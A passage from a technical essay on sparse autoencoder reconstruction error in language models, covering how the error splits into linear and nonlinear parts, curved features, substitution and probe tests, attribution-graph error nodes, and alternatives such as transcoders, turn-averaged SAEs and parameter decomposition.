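$$e(x) = \text{Dense}(x) \;+ \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i\,y_i \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(w_i\,y_i - \hat{w}_i\,\hat{y}_i\big)$$

The second part is the missing features. The third is error that the SAE introduces. The hats mark the SAE's versions of the strengths and directions. For example, if a feature has a strength of 3 along $(1, 0)$ and the SAE reconstructs it as 2.5 along $(0.96, 0.28)$, the error is $(0.6, -0.7)$.

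Engels and colleagues think the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense term, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of errors the SAE itself introduces. This would explain why the nonlinear error stays constant as the dictionary grows, since a larger dictionary mainly reduces the number of missing features.

It also allows a rough estimate of the dense term. For SAEs with an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the fitted FVU as

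$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) comes to 0.31 for an SAE with 16,384 latents. About half of that error is nonlinear, or roughly 0.155 of the total variance. If the nonlinear part stays constant, an unlimited dictionary would have an FVU of 0.186, and subtracting the nonlinear part leaves about 0.03 for the dense term. This is a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so its exact value means little, but it suggests that very little of the error may be structure that the model has and sparse dictionaries can't learn.

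### Can a linear map separate the sources?

Nobody knows the true composition of a real activation, so Engels and colleagues tested their method on artificial ones. They took an SAE's own reconstructions, which really are sparse sums of known directions, and passed them through the SAE again. To imitate missing features, they masked some of the latents. To imitate the dense term, they added random noise to the input, and to imitate introduced error, they added noise to the output. The estimates from the linear map correlated with the amounts of noise as follows:

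| | Estimated dense term | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise added to the output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method clearly distinguishes the two kinds of noise, but the test's design partly guarantees this result. The noise in the output is unrelated to the activation, so no linear map could predict it. A real SAE's errors depend on the activation, and some may be linear. For instance, an SAE that made every reconstruction 10% too short would introduce a perfectly linear error. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% too short, although Engels and colleagues show that this accounts for only part of the linear error.

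A second check failed. Engels and colleagues generated activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, using about 100 at a time, and left some directions out of the reconstruction. They added no noise, so all the error came from the missing features. On their account, a linear map should have recovered this error, but it did worst when an intermediate number of features was missing. They suspect that random directions lack some structure that real features have.

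A short calculation suggests what went wrong. Suppose the missing features hold a share $q$ of the variance and overlap evenly with the learned features in every direction. A linear map then can't tell which part of an activation is missing. Its best guess is that a fraction $q$ of every activation is missing, which leaves an unexplained share of

$$q(1-q)$$

The unexplained share is zero when nothing or everything is missing and largest when half is missing, which matches the failed check. If $q$ is 0.25, the unexplained share is about 0.19. Three quarters of the error would then count as nonlinear, even though it consisted entirely of missing linear features.

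Real activations are probably more favourable than this. If the same calculation applied to the SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU would fall from 0.21 to 0.17 as the dictionary grew from 16,384 latents to about a million, but it actually stays roughly constant. The map would also predict only 31% of the smallest SAE's error, but it actually predicts about half. Still, features in superposition share dimensions, so some missing features have probably ended up in the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues accept that the nonlinear error is only an upper limit on the error the SAE introduces.

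### Do the two parts differ?

Engels and colleagues also compared the linear and nonlinear parts of real errors. The length test gave a noticeably lower score for the nonlinear part, which suggests that it contains fewer sparse features. They then took an SAE whose error divided about equally between the two parts and trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAEs had an FVU of 0.54 on the linear part and 0.59 on the nonlinear part. Automatic labels for the latents trained on the linear part scored about five percentage points higher than labels for those trained on the nonlinear part.

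These differences are in the direction that Engels and colleagues predicted, but they are modest for a comparison between real features and an SAE's mistakes. The comparison also favors the linear part because, as a linear function of the activation, it inherits the activation's sparse structure, including weakened copies of features that the SAE has already learned.

The label scores are hard to interpret either way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments in which Korznikov and colleagues froze some of an SAE's weights at random values or kept its directions close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Latents trained on an SAE's reconstruction error might therefore score quite well too.

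In another experiment, Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B with its layer 20 activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error. Each part reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps helping slightly more than expected. The improvement from the nonlinear part doesn't show that this part belongs to the model. If the SAE has reconstructed a feature inaccurately, adding the difference back corrects the mistake and improves the predictions, just as restoring a missing feature would. Other experiments are needed to find out whether the model uses anything in the error.

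### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear part

If the SAE introduces the nonlinear error, a better SAE should have less of it. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder's directions and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that selects latents step by step to reduce the remaining error. It used as many latents per token as the original encoder. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but nonlinear FVU barely changed. They suggest that the new method mainly corrected easy linear errors, such as reconstructions that were too short.

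So the encoder's choice of latents is probably not the main source of the nonlinear error. The SAE could still introduce this error if its directions are slightly wrong, or if its limit on active latents forces it to drop features it has learned. The limit would explain why the nonlinear FVU falls when L0 rises but not when the dictionary grows. Both explanations also fit Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that most public SAEs have an L0 that is too low, which distorts their directions.

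Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the nonlinear error from other SAEs. The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block, each of which has its own SAE. Reconstructions from these SAEs predicted only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer 20 SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but this is less impressive because calculating the nonlinear error involves subtracting that reconstruction.

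If Engels and colleagues are right, the constant term in a scaling law, which is the error that would remain with an unlimited dictionary, comes mostly from the SAE's own mistakes rather than from parts of the model that sparse directions can't describe. It may therefore be the part of the error that is least informative about the model. A large constant term would be mostly an artefact of the method, and poor evidence for housekeeping directions or any other unusual structure.

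The linear error is a better place to look for such structure, because it should contain most of the dense term. Meaningful information could end up there if the model spreads it over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) compares a simple cue in reasoning text, such as the recurring word "wait", with variation in how the text phrases and organises the reasoning. The cue can occupy one direction, but the variation may need many. Suppose each has a length of 1 and the variation is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions. The cue then has a size of 1 along its direction, and the variation has a size of 0.1 along each of its directions, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps the cue and removes all the variation. The paper proves that an idealised sparse decoder recovers exponentially less of such a component as the component's number of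 dimensions grows. The proof shows how an SAE could lose meaningful dense structure, but not how much of a real SAE's error consists of it.

### Recovering missing features from medical text

Missing features should be easier to recover from text in which they are common. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while the examples of general-purpose latents on medical text included ones for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

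A linear map also predicted less of the medical SAEs' error. This supports the idea that much of the linear error in general-purpose SAEs is missing features. It also suggests that researchers can find some of Olah's dark matter by training SAEs on different text rather than enlarging the dictionary. But the comparison favours the medical SAEs because they were trained on the same kind of text it used. Much of that text consists of exam questions in a uniform format, which may also make it easier to reconstruct.

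The remaining error was smaller but more nonlinear. O'Neill and colleagues report a higher nonlinear FVU, which measures the amount of nonlinear error rather than its share of the total. Taken literally, this means that the nonlinear error grew while the total error shrank. That is possible in the model of Engels and colleagues, since an SAE can make errors on any feature it learns, so replacing missing features with learned ones could add new errors. A higher nonlinear share alone would not imply this growth. For example, if the linear part fell from 0.15 to 0.03 and the nonlinear part from 0.15 to 0.13, the nonlinear share would rise from 50% to 81% even though both parts shrank.

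### Errors from curved features

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the error that larger dictionaries don't remove depends on the shape of the surface on which activations lie. An SAE approximates a curved surface with flat pieces, each of which fits well only near the point where it touches the surface. For example, a tangent to a circle of radius 1 is about 0.005 away from the circle at 0.1 radians from the point of contact, and about 0.02 away at 0.2 radians.

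Zaher and colleagues analysed 844 public SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Across the layers of the 9B model, a single measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in how quickly error falls as the dictionary grows. Measures of shape also predicted the results for held-out blocks of layers better than depth alone did. They could estimate a constant term at six layers, and it was higher in those with more curvature and more dimensions.

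Curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces to separate their effects. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a likely example of such an error. The model stores the count along a curve, and the ten latents that Gurnee and colleagues found follow it closely but with slight kinks, each of which is a small reconstruction error. The error grows and shrinks repeatedly as the count moves from one latent to the next, so a linear map would have trouble predicting it. It would therefore count mostly as nonlinear error, which Engels and colleagues describe as introduced by the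 SAE. The model doesn't compute with the kinks, but they are indirect evidence that it represents the count as a curve.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that curvature alone doesn't explain a permanent error. A larger dictionary can use more, smaller pieces, and halving the length of each piece reduces the gap to about a quarter. Zaher and colleagues claim only that the error shrinks slowly over the dictionary sizes people can train. Curvature also doesn't easily explain why the nonlinear FVU stays constant in the middle layers, since smaller pieces should reduce it.

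Curved features might also keep an SAE from finding rare features, which would connect the two meanings of dark matter. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a choice about how to allocate latents. An on-or-off feature needs only one latent, which leaves the others for rarer features. A curve can use many latents, each reducing the loss a little further. If the curve is common enough, giving it more latents may reduce the loss more than learning a rare feature would.

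Two rates determine which happens. Let the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature be proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the loss on a curve covered by $n$ latents be proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the loss on the curve falls so slowly that the SAE keeps assigning new latents to it. In one simulation with a single very common curve, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Its loss would have kept improving with size, so the problem could not have been detected from the scaling law alone.

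Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this situation, because nobody has measured either rate. In their experiments with artificial curves, SAEs could use dozens or even thousands of latents on a curve when every point was the same distance from the origin. When the distance varied, as it would for a feature that varies in strength, the SAEs stopped adding latents to the curve much sooner. If real features vary in this way, larger dictionaries should keep learning rarer features.

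## Does the model use what the reconstruction leaves out?

An SAE's error might contain missing features, badly fitted curves and the SAE's own mistakes, but the model's later layers might not use any of it. In that case, the error would be a by-product, even if it accounted for much of the variance. The simplest check is to remove the error and see whether the model's predictions change.

### Replacing activations with reconstructions

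To take the error away, researchers put the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of the activation $x$ and run the remaining layers as usual. They measure the damage with the KL divergence, which compares the original probabilities $p_i$ for the next token with the new ones $q_i$:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree. If the model originally gave "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10%, and the substitution makes them equally likely, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

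Almost any change to an activation does some damage, so the test needs a baseline change of the same size that is unrelated to the SAE. In 2024, when the test was new, this baseline was a step in a random direction, with all directions equally likely. In GPT-2 small, over 2 million tokens, reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random steps of the same length, depending on the layer. The ratio mostly stayed above two when only one token's activation was replaced, so errors building up across tokens didn't fully explain the gap. SAEs seemed to drop parts of the activation that the model relied on unusually heavily.

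### Why the baseline decides the result

A random direction is too weak a baseline, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the model has presumably learned to respond to the directions that vary. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along each of the others. A random step has, on average, 1% of its squared length in the first dimension. The difference between two real activations has about 50% there, because $100/(100 + 99) \approx 0.5$. If later layers depend only on the first dimension, a step along this difference changes their input about seven times as much as a random step of the same length.

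Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, changed GPT-2 small's activation at the last token of short texts and measured the effect on its predictions. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations had much more effect than vectors for which all directions were equally likely. They also found that real activations sit on plateaus. In one set of examples, the predictions barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40°, whereas artificial starting points had no such tolerance. They tentatively suggest that models suppress the small amounts of interference that superposition creates. A random step changes thousands of inactive features slightly, and might not change any of them enough to affect the predictions.

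There was a flaw in how they chose directions, however. To move an activation $x$ towards a target $t$, they followed the direction $t - x$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the activation is

$$(1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,t$$

A step toward the target adds some of the target but also weakens everything in the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that such steps do more damage than steps that leave the original intact. They proposed stepping along the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$, instead. If activations are sums of features plus a constant offset, the offset cancels, and the difference is a sum of feature directions, some with negative coefficients.

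Lee and Heimersheim then repeated the substitution test, again on about 2 million tokens. Reconstructions still did much more damage than steps in purely random directions. But at layer 6, for SAEs with a range of L0 values, they did nearly the same damage as steps along the difference between two activations. The match was looser at other layers, where reconstructions sometimes did more damage than these steps and sometimes less, according to a longer write-up. Most of the original gap therefore came from the shape of activation space, though nobody has explained the variation between layers.

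So the error affects the model more than arbitrary noise does, but not consistently more than ordinary variation of the same size. This result is much less alarming than the first, but it doesn't make the error harmless, because an equally large piece of another text's activation would also do real damage.

Lee and Heimersheim tried the better baseline with both real activations and random vectors that had the same covariance. Average KL divergence was almost the same for both, although only the real activations contain whatever features the model has. This measure therefore can't distinguish an error full of features from noise with a similar covariance.

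Some of the damage may also come from errors the SAE introduces rather than from what it leaves out. If it reconstructs a feature in a slightly wrong direction, the error may affect later layers as though another feature were weakly present.

A large reconstruction error can have little effect on a model's predictions. End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve those predictions, generally have a large reconstruction error but a small KL divergence. The model may still normally use the variance they discard, because an end-to-end SAE may produce the same predictions through different computations in the later layers.

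### Probes on reconstructions

Smith and colleagues tested for one piece of information, whether a user's request had harmful intent, instead of measuring overall damage. They trained one linear probe on the full activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and another on an SAE's reconstructions of those activations.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, text designed to get the model to comply. Some harmless prompts contained harmful-looking text, such as a request that the model was asked to repeat in capital letters. A second set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used different disguises, to test whether the probes would generalise.

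They scored the probes by AUC, which for a graded score is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. The probe on full activations scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The probe on reconstructions lost this much:

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
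| Finetuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar prompts, the chance of misranking a pair rose from under 0.1% to about 5%. Finetuning the SAE on chats recovered only a fifth of the loss, so a lack of chats in its original training data probably wasn't the main problem.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards information relevant to harmful intent. This is the natural reading, but the loss appears almost only on unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstruction might instead preserve the information and make some misleading cue in the training prompts easier to pick up. One could test this by training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts. If it did as well as a probe trained on their full activations, the reconstructions would still contain the information. In either case, the reconstruction error contains something that helps a probe to generalise.

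That satisfies the first of the four tests, that a state carries information, but not the second, that the model uses it. The labels describe the request, so a prompt still counts as harmful when a jailbreak succeeds and the model complies. When a probe classifies such a prompt correctly, it detects information that didn't stop the model from answering.

Swapping errors between requests could test whether the model uses the information in them. Researchers could combine the reconstruction of a harmful request with the error from a harmless one, then do the reverse, and check whether the model refuses more often when the error comes from the harmful request. As a control, they could swap errors between two harmful requests, which should disturb the activations about as much without changing the intent. If only the first kind of swap changed how often the model refused, the model would be using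 information about intent from the error. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

### Explanations that end in an error

Attribution graphs trace a model's prediction back through the features that contributed to it, and they include the reconstruction error as a possible contributor. The standard version comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model with 18 layers.

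They first train a cross-layer transcoder to predict the output of every feed-forward block. For a given prompt, they then build a copy of the model in three steps:

1. They replace the output $y$ of each feed-forward block with the transcoder's prediction $\hat{y}$.
2. They fix the attention weights and normalisation scales at the values they had in the original model.
3. At each layer and token, they add back the error, $e = y - \hat{y}$, as a constant.

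The copy gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that prompt, because the errors are specific to the input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

Fixing attention and normalisation makes the contributions between features simple sums. An error $e$ contributes

$$e^{\top} J\, w$$

to a later feature, where $w$ is the direction that detects the feature and $J$ describes how attention and the residual stream carry a vector forward from one place to the other. Adding up all such contributions, from tokens, earlier features and errors, gives the feature's value before its threshold.

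In the resulting graph, an error node has connections going out but none coming in. The method uses a feature's detecting direction to find what made the feature active. An error has no such direction because it is just what remains after a subtraction, so the method can't trace it any further back.

Two scores measure how much this matters. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens and not to an error. The completeness score gives partial credit, by asking what share of each important node's input comes from something other than an error. Suppose a prediction gets 80% of its input from feature B and 20% from errors. B gets 70% from feature A, and A gets 75% from the prompt, with errors supplying the rest each time. The replacement score is

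$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.42$$

The completeness score is the average of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75, weighted by each node's influence on the prediction, or about 0.75. So even when errors supply only a quarter of the typical node's input, more than half of the explanation can trace back to errors.

### How much influence passes through errors?

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score means that 39% of the influence comes from errors. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was nearly as high (0.78), but the replacement score was only 0.37. Paths through that graph tend to be longer, so errors can enter at more points.

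The cross-layer transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, far below 39%. For the largest one trained on Haiku it was 21.7%.

More recent dictionaries for small open models do better on these scores. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Its transcoders left 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained, more than Anthropic's did in the 18-layer model, yet errors supplied only about 20% of the influence. The models and prompts differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it's another sign that unexplained variance is a poor guide to the error's influence.

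Training a transcoder to preserve predictions doesn't necessarily help either. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues (2025) describe finetuning GPT-2 transcoders to bring the model's predictions closer to the original's without adding errors back. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried optimising the replacement score directly and found the results unstable and noisy.

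These shares are estimates from the graph, and there are reasons to treat them with caution:

- **Cancellation.** The calculation ignores the signs of contributions. If features contribute 3 to a later feature and two errors contribute 1 and −1, the errors cancel out completely but count as 40% of the influence.
- **The transcoder's own mistakes.** If a block really contributes 4 to a later feature and the transcoder predicts 5, the error contributes −1. It then counts as a sixth of the influence, although all it does is correct the transcoder.
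- **Constant errors.** The copy holds errors fixed, but in the real model they would change along with everything else. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both in the same way, their responses were fairly similar one layer later and diverged over further layers. Fixed errors may be part of the reason, along with the fixed normalisation.

Ameisen and colleagues checked influence against ablation and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's estimated influence on another feature and the effect of removing the first feature. This check was on features, so it supports the figures on errors only indirectly.

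Still, errors sometimes make up so much of a graph that little is left to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so they couldn't tell what had activated the features for refusal. Anthropic's April 2025 update describes another graph that didn't show the cause of a refusal, largely for the same reason. Lindsey and colleagues write that errors are in many cases too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits.

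An explanation that ends in reconstruction error is incomplete, but the missing cause may still represent something. In the malware example, the model presumably detected either the request or the attempt to disguise it, and both are facts about the text. Scrambled text is also rare in training data, so we would expect a transcoder to handle it badly. Most likely, the model represented something for which the transcoder had no feature.

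The cause missing from the reconstruction is still in the model, whose neurons produced all of $y$. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects directly through its neurons, which leave no reconstruction error. About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. An error node therefore shows where the dictionary's description fails, but gives little information about what kind of thing it failed to describe.

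### What a causal effect establishes

A pure by-product would have no causal effect, so the substitution tests make it very unlikely that the whole error is one, particularly since restoring either its linear or its nonlinear part repairs some of the damage. But the error is a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a few of them could cause most of the effect while the rest do nothing.

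A causal effect is much less useful for distinguishing a representation from a housekeeping direction. In the toy model of confidence, suppose an SAE reconstructs the activation $(4, 3, 0, 12)$ as $(4, 3, 0, 0)$. Dropping the fourth coordinate raises the probability of "tea" from 56% to 76%, and the KL divergence is 0.30 bits.

The damage is the same whether that coordinate represents the model's risk of error or only supports the computation without representing anything. Telling these two possibilities apart would again require swapping its values between tokens.

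In the toy model this is easy, because the error lies along a single known direction. A real error may combine missing features, corrections to the SAE's mistakes and changes in length, in proportions that vary by token. Swapping whole errors could show that some part of them has to match the text, but the rest might still be housekeeping. Researchers would need a way to separate the parts before they could test each one.

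## Would another way of decomposing the model explain the rest?

An SAE learns only from a collection of activations, with no information about what the model does with them next. Two interpretability researchers argued in 2025 that SAEs are therefore likely to find features of the activations, which help describe how the activations are distributed, rather than features of the model, which are the units the model computes with. Roughly, the best features of the activations describe them in the fewest bits, while the best features of the model give the simplest diagram of the whole computation, with the fewest connections between features.

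If they are right, some latents may be hard to label only because the SAE divided the activations in the wrong places. A method that takes the model's computation into account should then replace them with directions people can label. If the same hard-to-label structure appears however researchers decompose the model, the decomposition method is less likely to be the cause.

### One useful direction out of ten

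The researchers' simplest example is a feed-forward block with ten hidden units that takes a number $x$ and has to output roughly $x^2$. Each unit computes $\text{ReLU}(ax + b)$ for its own $a$ and $b$, and the output is a weighted sum of the ten. Here is one solution for $x$ between −5 and 5. Five units handle positive inputs by computing

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-3) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-4)$$

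and the other five do the same with $-x$ in place of $x$. An input of 3 gives the first five units the values 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, so the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. An input of −3 gives those values to the other five units, and the output is again 9. Between whole numbers, the output is at most 0.25 too high.

The output depends only on how far the hidden activation extends along one direction, $w = (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2)$. The nine directions perpendicular to $w$ are by-products, but they can look more important than $w$. If positive and negative inputs are equally common at every size, the hidden activations vary most along a direction that separates positive inputs from negative ones. That direction is perpendicular to $w$, so variation along it has no effect on the output.

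An SAE might learn one latent for positive inputs and another for negative ones. Each would be active on about half of all inputs and would have an obvious label, but neither would match the direction the model uses. Ablating either latent would still change the output, because its direction overlaps with $w$.

A reader who tried the example pointed out in the comments that gradients can recover the right direction. The gradient of the output with respect to the hidden activation describes how the output responds to a small change in each unit, and here it is always $w$. But one of the researchers reported that methods optimising such gradients for sparsity had been brittle and hard to train.

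In a more realistic version, 40,000 hidden units compute 80,000 functions, with ten units for each function, so the functions have to share units. Each function also has several unused directions. An SAE would probably find directions loosely related to each task without matching the one that matters. These directions would almost make sense, as many poorly labelled latents do.

The example has limited relevance to dense latents, though, because most research on them uses SAEs trained on the residual stream. The example's by-products exist only inside the feed-forward block, which writes just the useful result to the residual stream. Another of the researchers' examples does apply to the residual stream. Suppose a model receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. The curve will still be present in the activations, and an SAE will use latents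 to describe it.

### Colours and shapes

An SAE can also combine features that the model keeps separate. Suppose an activation represents a red or blue square or circle, and later layers read its colour and shape independently. An SAE with four latents could have one for each colour and one for each shape, or one for each combination, such as "red square". Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, but a red square takes two active latents in the first and only one in the second, so training favours the combinations.

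This could hide dense features. If the four kinds of object are equally common, "red" has a density of 0.5 but "red square" has a density of 0.25. The frequency penalty that Smith and colleagues tested would push the SAE further towards learning combinations. Under an ordinary L0 penalty, the penalty for separate colours and shapes is twice the penalty for combinations. With the squared term and $p_0 = 0.1$, the ratio is about 3.4. An SAE with few dense latents may therefore have combined the model's dense features with other features.

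Training doesn't always favour latents for combinations. If a scene contains three colours and three shapes in every pairing, describing the pairings takes nine latents, while describing the colours and shapes separately takes six. The researchers made this point, but added that the sparser dictionary isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

Some readers thought the argument was too pessimistic. One replied that latents for "red square" and "red circle" contain the right concepts, only divided up differently, so someone who wants to know what redness does can add up the effects of both. The researchers answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which describe the activations with no error. They thought the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out, from the later computation, which combinations matter. The reader responded that knowing a model's concepts without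 their exact structure is still very different from not knowing its concepts at all.

The reader's defence is reasonable for latents that people understand, but it doesn't help much with unlabelled ones, because nobody knows which latents to add together. Another reader suggested that steering or ablation could show whether the model uses a feature. One of the researchers asked how this would distinguish a real feature from a direction that merely resembles one, which is the problem with the latent for positive inputs above. They agreed that their argument wasn't conclusive. It shows how an SAE can go wrong, but not how many actual latents have gone wrong this way.

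### Separating what changes slowly

A modest change to the SAE would be to model dense structure separately. The reconstruction could be a sparse sum plus a component confined to, say, 50 directions, with no penalty for using those directions on every token. The second component should then replace dense latents that only span a shared subspace. Nobody appears to have published a test of this design on dense latents. Even if it worked, researchers would still have to find out what the 50 directions do.

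Temporal Feature Analysis, which Lubana and colleagues introduced, comes closest. It splits each activation into a part that one can predict from earlier tokens and a part that is new:

$$x_t = D\,z_{p,t} + D\,z_{n,t}$$

Both parts share the dictionary $D$. An attention mechanism computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ from the preceding activations, and this code need not be sparse. An ordinary TopK-style SAE then encodes the remainder as the sparse code $z_{n,t}$.

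Part of the motivation is that activations become more complicated as a text goes on. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe them locally rises steadily with position, whereas a TopK SAE has the same number of active latents on every token. They also proved that if the number of active latents is no larger than the local number of dimensions, an accurate SAE has to switch between sets of latents even for very similar activations. Some latents might then be hard to label because they turn on and off where little in the text has changed.

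On web text in Gemma 2 2B, the new method and the best ordinary SAE both explained about 79% of the variance in the activations. The new method therefore reorganised the explained part without noticeably shrinking the unexplained part. Its predictable component made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance on its own, as expected of a large component that changes slowly.

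The two components also captured different parts of the activations. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable code scored 0.75 against the slowly changing part and 0.18 against the fast-changing part. The new code's scores were almost exactly reversed. An ordinary TopK SAE mixed the two parts, scoring 0.35 against the slow one and 0.54 against the fast one. In stories, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike if both tokens belonged to the same event.

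This makes the method well suited to studying context-binding latents, which stay active for long stretches of text. If these latents mostly describe the continuing topic, they should disappear from the sparse code. Lubana and colleagues don't appear to have counted dense latents before and after the split, so it isn't known whether this happens. Researchers interpret the predictable code from its geometry, for example by checking which tokens have similar codes, because it doesn't come with a list of labels.

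### Averaging over a whole turn

In June 2026, Anthropic described a simpler way to separate slow features from fast ones. Its researchers complained that many SAE features are "boring" because they concern syntax or the exact words a model uses to express a decision. A conversation also produces an unmanageable number of them. With 128 active latents per token, a 200-token reply has 25,600 activations.

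*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the activations over each turn of a conversation and trains an SAE on the averages. A 200-token reply then has only 128 active latents. Averaging favours quantities that persist throughout the turn. If one quantity stays at 1 for all 200 tokens and another is set to 1 or −1 by an independent coin flip at each token, the first averages 1, while the second's average is typically about 0.07 in size.

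They compared the two kinds of SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had an active latent for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the turn-averaged labels to be the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick which of ten turns the labels described, it was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged labels and 95% with ordinary ones, which often name specific words.

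Averaging mostly removes the boring or obscure latents, so the better descriptions don't show that those latents had a hidden meaning. A dense latent that fires on about 40% of the tokens in every turn has nearly the same average everywhere, so the SAE's constant offset can account for it. Position within a sentence and moment-to-moment confidence would largely average out too. When Der and colleagues used the turn-averaged SAE on single tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times that of reconstructing every token as zero.

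Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, in which half the latents have to reconstruct the average and all of them together have to reconstruct each token. Its error on single tokens was 0.167 by the same measure, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary SAE. The nested SAE therefore still contains the token-level detail and would be a good place to look for dense latents, though they don't appear to have looked for them there.

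### Describing computations instead of activations

A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the block's hidden units. In the $x^2$ example, it is trained only on $x$ and the block's output, so its training data doesn't include the nine unused directions. But if its latents are ReLU units, it still needs about ten of them for an equally good approximation. Someone inspecting it would find latents for "above 2" and "above 3" and have to work out that together they compute a square.

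Transcoders also don't solve the problem of unused structure in the data. A reader of the 2025 argument gave the example of a block that only rotates its input. If the inputs lie on a curve, a transcoder may divide the curve among many latents and learn to rotate each piece separately, even though the model doesn't use the pieces. One of the researchers agreed, and also agreed that transcoders can mix colours with shapes as easily as SAEs can.

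In practice, transcoders have changed dense structure without removing it. Anthropic's transcoder still learned dense features, though the ten densest didn't form antipodal pairs.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the model's weights rather than its activations. One of the two researchers who made the 2025 argument has helped develop it. The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, split a network into components that were each as large as the whole network, so it required a lot of computation. Stochastic parameter decomposition replaced these with much smaller components and tested whether the model needed them by removing random amounts of each.

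Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the stochastic version to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads the activation along the direction $V_c$ and writes along the direction $U_c$. In the $x^2$ example, the output weights form a single row, so one subcomponent that reads along $w$ is enough. The nine unused directions need no subcomponents because no weights read them.

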